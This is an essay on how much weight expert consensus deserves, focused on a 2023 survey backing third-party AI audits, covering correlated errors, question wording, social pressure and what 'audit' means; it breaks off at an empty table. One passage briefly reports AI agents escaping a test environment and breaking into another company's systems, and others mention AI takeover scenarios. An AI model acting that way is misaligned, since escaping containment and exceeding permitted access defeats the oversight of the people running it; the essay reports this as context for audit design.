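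Most real panels are somewhere between these extremes. Suppose n experts make equally reliable estimates of some quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging cancels the errors that the experts don't share but leaves the shared ones, so the average is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. With 51 experts and a correlation of 0.2, that is 51/11, or about 4.6 independent estimates.

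| Correlation between errors | What 51 experts are worth | What 5,000 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 5,000 |
| 0.05 | 14.6 | 19.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent experts. At a correlation of 0.2, that limit is five, and adding another 4,949 experts to the panel adds the equivalent of less than half an independent expert. The panel's agreement can still be strong evidence. In the earlier example, 4.6 independent judges who all endorsed a proposal would multiply the odds by about 50, which would take a reader from 50% to 98% confidence. This conversion is rough because the formula applies to numerical estimates, not votes, and the 0.2 is an illustration, not a measurement of AI experts.

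Adding more experts also makes a majority more reliable only up to a point. Condorcet's theorem implies that very large groups are infallible, which Dietrich and Spiekermann consider untenable. They trace the problem to a tension between two of its conditions, that votes are independent and that voters are competent. Votes are independent only if we hold fixed everything the voters have in common, including their shared evidence. But that evidence is sometimes misleading, and then most voters are likely to be wrong. The version of the theorem they prefer assumes only that voters tend to be competent, meaning that they face helpful circumstances at least as often as equally misleading ones. Larger groups still do better under this assumption, but even an infinitely large group's chance of being right is only the chance that circumstances are helpful plus half the chance that they are neutral.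 For example, if there were a 15% chance that what experts have read about audits points the wrong way, and otherwise it pointed the right way, an infinitely large panel would still be wrong 15% of the time.

### When near-unanimity is a warning

Fifty-one independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would endorse a good proposal by 36 votes to 15 on average. They would produce exactly 50 endorsements about three times in ten million. The 2023 result is therefore very unlikely under the assumptions that gave the figure of 10^18. Either the judges were much more than 70% accurate on this question, or something else led them to agree.

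*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that unanimous evidence can lower confidence. Its example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain that may have been made there or in Italy. A laboratory tests the pot repeatedly for a trace element found in British clay, because each test has a 30% error rate. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If every test is positive, confidence in a British origin rises to about 95% after five tests. Further positive results then make it more likely that the maker added the element, so confidence falls back towards 50%.

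Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. If one line-up in a hundred is so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. They also mention an ancient Jewish rule under which a defendant whom all the judges condemned went free. The Talmud explains that the court had to delay the sentence for a day in the hope of finding new points for the defence, and Gunn and colleagues think the rule also makes sense statistically.

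A similar calculation shows that a divided survey panel can be far more convincing than a nearly unanimous one. Suppose a reader starts out undecided about audits and allows a 1% chance that some shared influence would make each expert endorse them with 98% probability, whether audits are good or bad. After 50 endorsements out of 51, the reader should be almost certain that the influence is at work, and should still put the chance that audits are good at 50%. If the reader had allowed only a one-in-a-million chance of such an influence, the same vote would raise that figure to about 64%. A vote of 36 to 15 would be almost impossible under the shared influence, so it would count as independent evidence and give odds of about 50 million to one that audits are good.

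The model's result is pessimistic because it assumes the shared influence is unrelated to the truth. Gunn and colleagues relax this assumption. If 80% of the adulterated pots are British, confidence settles at 80% instead of 50%. If the test still distinguishes slightly between British and Italian pots after adulteration, enough positive results will eventually raise confidence again.

Experts may also agree because the answer is obvious. Nearly all doctors would endorse washing hands before surgery, and their agreement is no reason for suspicion. An obvious truth or a shared mistake could produce a 50–1 vote, and either would make that vote more than a million times as likely as it would be among independent judges who are each right 70% of the time. If the vote is equally likely under both explanations, it does nothing to distinguish them. A reader who thought beforehand that an obvious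 truth was three times as likely as a shared mistake should end up about 75% confident that the experts are right, whether the panel has 51 members or 5,000. To tell the two explanations apart, the reader needs to know something about how the experts reached their view.

### Tests for distinguishing knowledge from mere agreement

Goldman proposes a test for whether one expert's agreement with another adds evidence. Given that the first expert believes a claim, the second must be more likely to believe it if it is true than if it is false. Otherwise, the second is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector" of the first, and adds no evidence. The clearest example is a guru's followers, who believe whatever he believes. A follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time also adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

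The second expert could pass the test in two ways. They may have reached the belief by a separate route, such as their own experiment. Or they may have heard the first expert's reasons, looked for objections the first had missed, and found answers to them. Either way, they had a chance of noticing an error that the first expert would have missed.

Other philosophers think Goldman discounts dependent experts too heavily. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind this test does not always hold and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. In 2013, Jennifer Lackey argued that a person who relies on someone else's opinion can still add evidence. Barnett presents her argument through a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad checks the answer, his agreement means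 that it survived a check. If he only considers whether Beth is good at logic and then trusts her, his agreement is still evidence that she is. He adds nothing only if he copies blindly. Lackey thinks this is because blind copying is irrational, so he is no longer as good a judge as Beth.

Barnett accepts much of this but argues that dependence still matters. He imagines millions of people who determine the sex of chickens by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody misapplies. Although they are rational and may never have met, a million of them agreeing that a chicken is male is no better evidence than one of them saying so. He thinks the value of agreement as evidence depends on whether someone could have predicted it in advance. If the first opinion makes the second certain, the second adds nothing. If Chad sometimes corrects the answers he copies, his agreement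 was not certain in advance and does count.

Reliable experts often agree simply because they are reliable, so Barnett's definition of complete independence allows for this. Two experts are completely independent if learning one's opinion doesn't change the probability of the other's, both given that the claim is true and given that it is false. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six. If Beth endorses a claim, a reader who started at 50% should become 83% confident in it. Chad's agreement raises this to 96% if he is completely independent of Beth, but leaves it at 83% if he was certain to copy her.

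An expert who first heard of audits from a colleague, then examined the proposal and accepted it, should still count as some evidence for audits. The field's endorsements should therefore not be counted as one just because its ideas have common origins. How much evidence such an expert adds depends on how likely they were to reject the proposal if it was bad.

Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, looks at the group as a whole. Researchers may agree for all kinds of reasons, Miller points out, including a common bias or a common enemy. A consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He names three conditions under which this is so:

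- Social calibration, meaning that the members use the same terms in the same way and accept the same standards of evidence.
- Apparent consilience of evidence, meaning that different kinds of evidence seem to point to the same conclusion.
- Social diversity, meaning that people with different backgrounds and interests hold the view.

Agreement among several very different social groups is stronger evidence than agreement within one, because a bias or an enemy that explains why one group holds a view is less likely to explain why the others do.

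All of this assumes that individual experts are more likely to be right than wrong, but expertise in a subject does not guarantee it. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein came from opposing traditions, one that stressed the errors of intuition and one that admired the skill of experienced professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on whether the environment is regular enough to predict and whether the person has been able to learn its regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Medicine and firefighting are fairly predictable, while long-term political events are nearly unpredictable. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that people gain expertise from experience only if it gives them immediate and accurate feedback.

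These conditions apply to intuition more than to careful analysis, but respondents to the 2023 survey worked so quickly that many of their answers must have been close to intuitive. A tester who tries to make a model reveal dangerous information can see within minutes whether the attempt worked, and so can become skilled at it. But it may take years to learn whether a clean audit has made a government complacent, and the causes may remain unclear even then. Experts can therefore be excellent at testing models without having learned to judge reliably how audits affect governments.

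Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence that someone is an expert. Only an expert can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place can check the prediction on the day. Similarly, once audits exist, outsiders can start to check what experts predicted about them, though the results are harder to see than an eclipse.

### How alike AI safety experts are

It is hard to know how many of AI experts' beliefs come from the same sources. Employers are the easiest influence to trace, and AGI labs employed nearly half of the 2023 respondents. But a breakdown by sector does not show who trained the other respondents or who funds their work.

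Funding can shift the conclusions of a whole field. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He also warns that a research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract money, and that outsiders would find this hard to detect. In AI, Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends extensively on industry funding and that industry is prominent among its attendees and leadership, though he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage the problem. None of this shows that funding has biased anyone's opinion of audits, and the direction of any bias is not obvious. AI companies might prefer audits to stricter regulation, while non-profits may find it easier to raise money for work on audits if people believe in them.

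Interviews provide more direct evidence about what experts assume. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, summarises interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how advanced AI might develop and what to do about it. Some experts were asked more questions than others, so the counts are minimums and not poll results. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, and opinions may have changed since.

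Everyone the interviewer approached was at least somewhat persuaded that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, a disaster that permanently destroys humanity's potential. This was partly a result of how the interviewer chose them, so it isn't a finding about AI researchers in general. It does show how a panel of safety experts can share an important belief before anyone asks them a question. Several common criticisms of the AI safety community also suggest too little independence, including that it is too insular, relies too much on theoretical argument, and has "not enough independent thought".

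On other questions the 17 disagreed more than the interviewer had expected. Seven thought the first human-level AI would roughly resemble the language models of the time, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Four expected a very rapid transition once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. Some worried more about instability, extreme inequality or the gradual loss of human influence than about a takeover. The interviewer asked them to reason from their own understanding rather than defer to others, which may have revealed differences that a questionnaire would miss. No one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential and often pessimistic organisation, was available to take part, so the real range of opinion was probably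 wider.

Saeri and colleagues also found sharp disagreement about the likelihood of catastrophe, and Bommasani describes AI researchers' views as widely spread on many subjects. But 49 of the fifty statements had majority agreement among the 2023 respondents. If even a few of the practices they endorsed would do more harm than good, the panel's endorsement is weaker evidence than agreement among more selective judges would be.

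Experts who disagree about whether AI is likely to seize power may still share an assumption on which audits depend, that an outside tester would notice a dangerous model. Their disagreement is therefore little evidence that their views on audits are independent. But if people who expect a takeover and people who dismiss the idea both support audits, their support at least does not depend on who is right about takeovers. That is better evidence of robustness than agreement among people who all expect the same future. A survey could check for this kind of agreement by asking respondents about both subjects and comparing the answers.

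Expert support for audits does moderately well on Miller's conditions. The similar level of support among lab staff, academics and people in civil society is some evidence of social diversity. Social calibration is weaker because the 2023 statement was so vague, and there was little consilience because hardly any evidence existed about how such audits turn out. The 2024 survey partly helps with Goldman's test. Some respondents raised objections and most still rated audits as effective, which looks like his second route to independence, in which an expert examines the objections before agreeing. But respondents were told to assume good execution, so they did not have to answer the objection that auditors might do the job badly.

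Some interview participants also thought that the community had made a mistake by supporting the leading AGI companies, because this had encouraged a race between them. Others criticised the campaign for a pause in AI development as unhelpful. There was no consensus on these criticisms, and they may be wrong, but some people in the field believe that well-meant interventions by their own colleagues have backfired.

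Climate science has procedures that reduce some of these problems. According to Bommasani, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change openly asks governments and organisations to nominate experts, then chooses authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, institutions and disciplines. The authors reach conclusions through repeated discussion instead of a vote. Where they cannot agree, they describe their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, and the reports can include alternative interpretations and comments from dissenting authors and reviewers. Discussion makes the authors' views less independent, but Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that it also gives each person more sources to draw on, and that it helps most when the group was diverse to begin with. A similar panel on audits could include safety specialists from other industries, whom the 2023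 survey largely missed and who may not share the AI field's assumptions about what a tester can detect.

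## Tests of how wording, stated costs and social pressure change agreement

The climate panel ties terms such as "likely" to numerical probabilities, which guards against people approving the same words but meaning different things by them. An expert's "agree" can also mislead because the question left out the intervention's downsides, or because the expert felt some pressure to agree. Researchers can test for each of these problems, but they have mostly tested voters and government analysts, and rarely people who work on AI.

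### One phrase, many beliefs

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate of the chances of an attack on Yugoslavia. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and the Board of National Estimates had agreed to call an attack that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a Board member, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the chairman and his colleagues had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

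These people had the same evidence and had gone over the same draft together. Kent wondered whether the Board had spent five months approving estimates "with no real agreement at all". Anyone can repeat his test on an endorsement by separately asking the people who approved a phrase what they meant by it on a finer scale, and seeing how much their answers vary. No one has published such a follow-up with the respondents to the 2023 survey.

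Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put numbers on common expressions in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. He counted a phrase as having consensus if at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Probably" passed, with 90% of analysts close to 75%, but "serious possibility" failed, with only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy officers close to their group's most common answer. Words for quantities did badly too. More than a quarter of respondents refused to put a range on "several", and those who did most often chose two to five. Uuk and colleagues used "several" in 2024 to summarise how many experts doubted the independence or competence of outside assessors.

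Fixed definitions of probability terms help, but people still misread them. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested the IPCC's terms on members of the public in 24 countries. People tended to read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. They interpreted the terms more accurately when the numerical range was printed next to each one.

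In AI ethics, the vague words are mostly names of principles. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents from companies, governments and other bodies. The documents converged on five principles: transparency (which appeared in 73 of them), justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But they differed substantially on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out, so counting only the principles would suggest more agreement than there was.

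People can also agree on a concrete-sounding measure while meaning different things by it. In June 2026, 86% of 1,007 likely voters in the United States agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The question didn't name a mechanism, and the report describes three very different kinds: controls on the specialised chips that AI needs, the power to withdraw or restrict a model already in use, and cutting off a data centre's electricity or network. A voter who wants governments to license chips could have agreed, and so could one who would be satisfied if a company could suspend its own customers' access. People also attach conflicting meanings to "audit".

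An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) suggests that when a question doesn't mention safeguards, AI researchers answer much as if safeguards were present. The researchers imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience, meaning that there was something it was like to be the model. They then rated their support for the project from −2 to +2. A randomly chosen third read that there were safeguards, a third read that there were none, and a third read nothing about safeguards. Mean support was 0.54 with safeguards, 0.52 when they went unmentioned, and −0.60 without them. The share who supported the project was 54% when safeguards went unmentioned and 22% when there were none.

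Researchers who read nothing about safeguards answered almost exactly like those who read that safeguards existed. The simplest explanation is that most of them assumed safeguards existed. If specialists read "third-party model audits" in the same way, they may have pictured competent auditors with proper access, and their 98% support would be little evidence for audits that lack either. The experiment used a hypothetical project unrelated to auditing, so it doesn't show how specialists read the audit statement, but it is a reason to run the same test on audits, which would be easy. One group of experts would see the 2023 statement as it stood, another would also read that auditors had full access, and a third would read that auditors saw only a model's answers.

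### Stating the price

When a question leaves out the cost of a measure, each respondent has to assume one. The invented audit law had an expected value of +4. If the law also delayed useful products, lowering its value by 3 units in every scenario, everyone who accepted the figures would still favour it. If the delay lowered its value by 5 units, none of them would. Most research on the effect of stating a cost in a question has studied the general public.

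*AI Governance*, by Fathom, a non-profit that works on the subject, reports a survey on how stated costs and trade-offs affect support for AI principles. In January and February 2026, 2,036 American respondents first rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, then saw them again with costs attached, and finally chose between principles that might conflict. Support for some principles hardly changed. Verification still had 86% support "even if it slows innovation", and accountability had 87% even if it created liability risks for companies.

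Support for other measures fell when questions included trade-offs. 83% of respondents favoured slowing the development of AGI until people understood the risks better when no trade-offs were mentioned. They split almost evenly when the question turned to international coordination to manage the slowdown. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control. A plausible reason for the difference is that liability falls on companies, while ceding national control means losing something many respondents value for themselves. Third-party audits take up AI companies' time and reduce their secrecy, so members of the public may accept them more easily than the lab staff among the 2023 respondents would.

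The result closest to audits before deployment concerns products for children. Axios reports that 90% of respondents thought it important to verify that such products are safe before anyone uses them. But when Fathom offered a choice between verification before launch and faster deployment with continued monitoring, the public was split. People still cared about children's safety but disagreed about whether a check before release was the best way to protect it, and the original question had offered no alternative.

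Fathom doesn't report randomly assigning people to different versions of the questions, and the same people seem to have answered all three sets. Someone who has just called accountability very important may not want to back down a few minutes later, which could make support look stronger than it is. The questions also differed in more than the stated tradeoff, so each drop in support is only a rough guide to the tradeoff's effect.

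The alternative offered can change agreement even more than a stated cost. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's when the other option was no regulation, but 21% chose a ban when the other option was mandatory safety standards. An identically worded ban on local data centres got 57% support when the alternative was data centres without AI rules and 38% when it was data centres with them. Endorsing an intervention means comparing it with an alternative, and the 2023 statement left respondents to choose what to compare audits with. Experts who compared audits with no scrutiny would be answering a different question from those who compared them with a government agency that had the power to block releases.

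Small changes to a question also changed the results, though by less. The institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and a majority supported it each time. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support, a formal review process before release had 65%, and federal testing for national security had 59%. Opposition never exceeded 24%. A legislator could safely conclude that voters want some oversight, but support varied enough between fairly similar proposals that the figure for one is a poor estimate for another.

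Experiments that randomise what people see give firmer evidence about causes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. It used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between pairs of invented proposals with varying features, to estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Proposals aimed at safety beat those aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. Respondents strongly supported regulation in general, but safety had a much smaller lead when they had to weigh it against something else they wanted. Neither objective came with a price, so the experiment does not show what people would pay for safety.

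People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. AI experts resemble this group more than they resemble the general public, so stating a trade-off might reduce their support for a safety measure more than the public's. But the 2023 respondents had thought about AI risk for a living, and they may have taken the trade-offs into account long before the survey.

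Information about benefits can also reduce support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment on 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects made people less favourable to regulating it. Unlike Fathom's questions, the messages did not mention any cost of regulation, but they may have reminded people of benefits that regulation could reduce.

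### When support survives the price

Several surveys point the other way from Fathom's. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered American voters, who consistently preferred regulation even if the United States might lose its lead in AI as a result. Gallup likewise found that Americans preferred to keep rules for safety and security even if development slowed. The different wording probably explains part of the discrepancy, since falling behind a rival is a different loss from ceding control to an international body.

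The best evidence on audits themselves is the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The University of Maryland programme briefed 1,202 American adults on several proposals and showed them arguments for and against, which experts from both sides had reviewed. One proposal would let the government audit AI programs that make decisions in fields such as healthcare, banking and hiring, and would require companies to fix any problems. After reading the arguments, 78% favoured it, compared with 77% in a similar survey in 2024.

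Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against such regulations convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, and 77% to 84% found each argument in favour convincing. Since 78% supported audits, at least 37% must have supported them while finding an objection convincing (59 + 78 − 100, using the lowest figure). Their support is better informed because they accepted a real drawback, but it is still a judgment that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

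This survey described no control group that answered without reading the arguments, so the effect of reading them is unknown. The audits were also a more definite proposal than the 2023 statement, and they covered systems that auditors can check against existing laws on discrimination and security, which is easier than deciding whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

Experts may be harder to persuade than the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts, some of whom had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Participants were slightly more concerned about AI risk after reading articles about AI safety, but the data were too weak to show that the articles had an effect. Experts may have settled views, or the sample may have been too small to reveal a small change. The articles argued that the risk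 was serious but did not state the cost of reducing it, so the experiment did not test how experts would respond to that cost.

### Agreeing under pressure

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) distinguishes two biases that may lead respondents to give answers they don't believe. Acquiescence bias is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever one thinks of it, because one wants to be agreeable, lacks motivation, or wants to give the researchers what they seem to want. For example, a rushed respondent may tick "agree" down a page even if nobody would mind a different answer. Social desirability bias is the wish to look good, and it matters mainly on sensitive questions. A careful respondent who privately doubts audits may still endorse them because they think admitting the doubt would look irresponsible.

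Acquiescence is easier to detect. A survey team can give a random half of the experts the opposite statement, such as "AGI labs may deploy powerful models without a third-party audit". If 98% of one half agreed with the original and 20% of the other half agreed with its opposite, then at least 18% of experts would apparently have agreed with whichever version they were given. The 2023 questionnaire did not include this check.

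An open question gives respondents no statement to agree with. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers differed greatly from the headlines about existential danger. The researchers might still agree that the danger matters, because people can agree that something is a concern even if it isn't the first one they think of. Asking experts an open question about what AI companies should do would show how many propose audits without prompting.

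Social desirability bias is harder to detect, because the people affected want to hide it. The usual tool is the list experiment. Suppose a survey shows half of its respondents four statements and asks only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus the statement on audits. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 3.0, about 90% of respondents support audits, though no one has had to reveal their own view of them. If 98% had supported audits when asked directly, the eight-point difference would be an estimate of the bias.

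The estimate is reliable only if the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others and people count honestly. The list also doesn't hide the answer of someone who agrees with everything on it, since a count of five reveals it. Social pressure may also push people in different directions, a complication that *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) examines. An academic might feel obliged to support audits of AI companies, while a company employee might feel uncomfortable supporting something the employer dislikes. The two errors could partly cancel, so an overall bias near zero would not prove that respondents had been frank.

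The main obstacle to running a list experiment on AI experts is sample size. If each person's count has a standard deviation of about 1, the difference between two groups of 25 has a standard error of about 0.28. A list experiment on the 51 respondents of 2023 would therefore have had a margin of error of about plus or minus 55 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 1,500 experts, more than five times as many as Saeri and colleagues recruited. *Hidden Topics* (2026) used list experiments on language models, which, unlike people, can answer the same questions thousands of times.

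No published study appears to have used a list experiment, or any comparable method, to measure how far social pressure inflates AI experts' support for safety measures, so the claim that some of this support is insincere is untested. Evidence from other subjects suggests that the effect would be modest. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared direct questions with thirty years of list experiments and found biases typically smaller than 10 percentage points, and close to zero on some subjects. A 10-point bias would account for about five of the 51 respondents, which would still leave around 45 who sincerely favoured audits. The 2023 respondents also showed some willingness to dissent, since 41% did not endorse scrutiny by rival labs.

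Anonymity probably helped by keeping each person's answers from colleagues and employers. But 33 of the 51 respondents let the team publish their names, and 98% of the panel agreed with the audit statement, so a reader could guess how any of the 33 had answered. Anonymity also doesn't reduce acquiescence or a person's wish to think of themselves as responsible.

A more serious limit of list experiments is that they cannot detect social pressure that has already shaped what experts believe. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's wants because of perceived social pressure. He argued that it reinforces itself: when people hide their doubts, others take the apparent consensus as sincere and hide theirs too, and the arguments behind the doubts drop out of public discussion. An expert in such a field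 could answer an anonymous questionnaire honestly and still be wrong because they had never heard the objections.

There is some evidence that AI safety researchers misjudge one another's views. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports on people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. At the time, they generally did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly thought that their community did. A vocal minority could produce that result without anybody hiding an opinion, and the finding doesn't concern audits. But researchers who misjudge their colleagues' forecasts could also misjudge their colleagues' enthusiasm for a policy.

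A simpler experiment than the list experiment could test part of Kuran's account. A survey team could tell a random half of the experts that it would publish their answers with their names, and promise the other half anonymity. The audit question has a yes-or-no answer, which varies less than a count of several statements, so the comparison would need far fewer people. If support were much higher among those who expected publication, social pressure would be affecting their answers. If support were equal, either there is little pressure or the pressure has already shaped what people privately believe.

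### What vague agreement is good for

People often have good reasons to be vague. When Kent proposed tying estimative phrases to fixed odds, opponents he called "poets" argued that a writer on uncertain matters can usually convey only a general idea, and that loose phrases do this well. Kent deplored their view but gave up on a fixed vocabulary and settled for winning over colleagues one at a time.

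The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the more ambitious defence in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), arguing that people who disagree about fundamental questions can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Judges with different theories of law may agree on who should win a case. Leaving the theory unstated means none of them has to lose on principles they care about, and it allows the law to develop as opinions change. Sunstein also described people who agree on a general principle but disagree about particular cases. For example, nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but many disagree about abortion.

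Agreement on a detailed policy and agreement on a general statement are both useful for AI policy, but the first is stronger evidence when it comes from people with very different outlooks. Suppose that a person who fears an AI takeover and another who worries about biased hiring software both support a law that specifies the auditors, their access, the standard and the penalty. They disagree only about the reasons for the law. The 2023 statement left the particulars open as well as the reasons, so agreement on it is weaker evidence.

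Such a statement can still bring together people who would otherwise have argued about details before anyone had worked on them. It can attract money and staff to write standards, which is close to the use Schuett and colleagues had in mind when they defended their abstract wording. A government with no audit policy might do well to start from it. But someone eventually has to write down who inspects what, and supporters who imagined different audits will then learn whether they agree, much as Kent's colleagues did when a reader asked them for the odds.

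## What "third-party audit" can mean, and how much the differences matter

Researchers disagree about what to call different kinds of auditors. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call auditors external if the organisation being audited hires them, and third-party only if it does not. Their third parties include regulators, journalists and non-profits. Under this definition, the 2023 survey statement that labs should "commission" third-party audits contradicts itself, because an auditor hired by the lab is not a third party. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call every auditor with a contract internal, including an outside firm that a company hires because a law requires it. If OpenAI hired an independent firm to test a model, Cen and Alur would call the firm an external auditor and Birhane and colleagues would call it an internal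 one. Most people who answered the survey would presumably have called it a third party.

Researchers define "audit" differently too. Birhane and colleagues use the word for any independent assessment of a specific target, against stated expectations, that aims at accountability. A journalist who tests a public chatbot for racial bias could meet that definition. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would call the journalist's work an assessment. They reserve "frontier AI audit" for rigorous outside checks of a developer's claims and practices, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Dreksler also worked on the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and the 2026 paper supplies many details that the surveys left out.

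In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a looser pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators still work without uniform rules.

### Seven choices behind the phrase

Anyone who wants to turn "third-party audit" into a practice has to make at least seven choices.

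The most obvious difference is who audits and who pays. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. An assessor who hopes for another contract might still soften a finding. Researchers in Gujarat, India, have tested what happens when auditors depend less on the firms they inspect.

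Auditors may examine a model, a company or a claim. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes three jobs for outsiders. They can check whether a developer's own tests were sound, test the model with their own methods, or lend the developer expertise it lacks. An outsider who lends expertise is helping with the company's work more than judging it. OpenAI had outsiders check a claim before it released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. It estimated how dangerous a malicious user could make the models through further training, then asked the outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat its experiments. It adopted some of their recommendations.

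Brundage and colleagues argue that tests of a model cannot establish that a company is safe, because harm can also come from poor security, bad decisions or models that the company uses only internally. They call treating a part as the whole an "abstraction error". But a wider audit is harder to do well. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford who studies evaluations, told NPR that widening the scope from a model to a system to many interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result.

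The longest technical argument, set out below, is about access, meaning what the auditor may see and use. It also matters how long before release the auditors start and whether anyone repeats the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model and the software around it. They want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding.

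Auditors also need a standard, because without one they can describe a model but have no agreed basis for failing it. Birhane and colleagues note that a standard can be as vague as a list of AI principles or as precise as the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that treats a hiring test as suspect if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Developers have no rule this precise for dangerous capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare.

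Audits differ in who controls access to the findings. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and classed their findings about an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that assessors should control their own findings. But Reuters reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over full reports. Another of Reuters' sources said that information companies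 regard as trade secrets can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

The last choice is what happens after a bad result. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides whether to fix the problem, delay the release or do nothing. The laws that Cen and Alur list carry fines, from $1,500 per violation for hiring software in New York City to 6% of worldwide turnover for large online platforms in the European Union. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic studies along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some audits led to the accountability they aimed for.

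If each of these seven choices had only two options, there would be 128 different audits (2^7). The choices can narrow an investigation considerably. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the only outside investigation in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They had access that few other outsiders have had, but the terms determined much of what they could discover.

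### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. At higher levels, auditors get more time and access and rely less on unverified claims from the company.

| Level | Length | What auditors may see | What they could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
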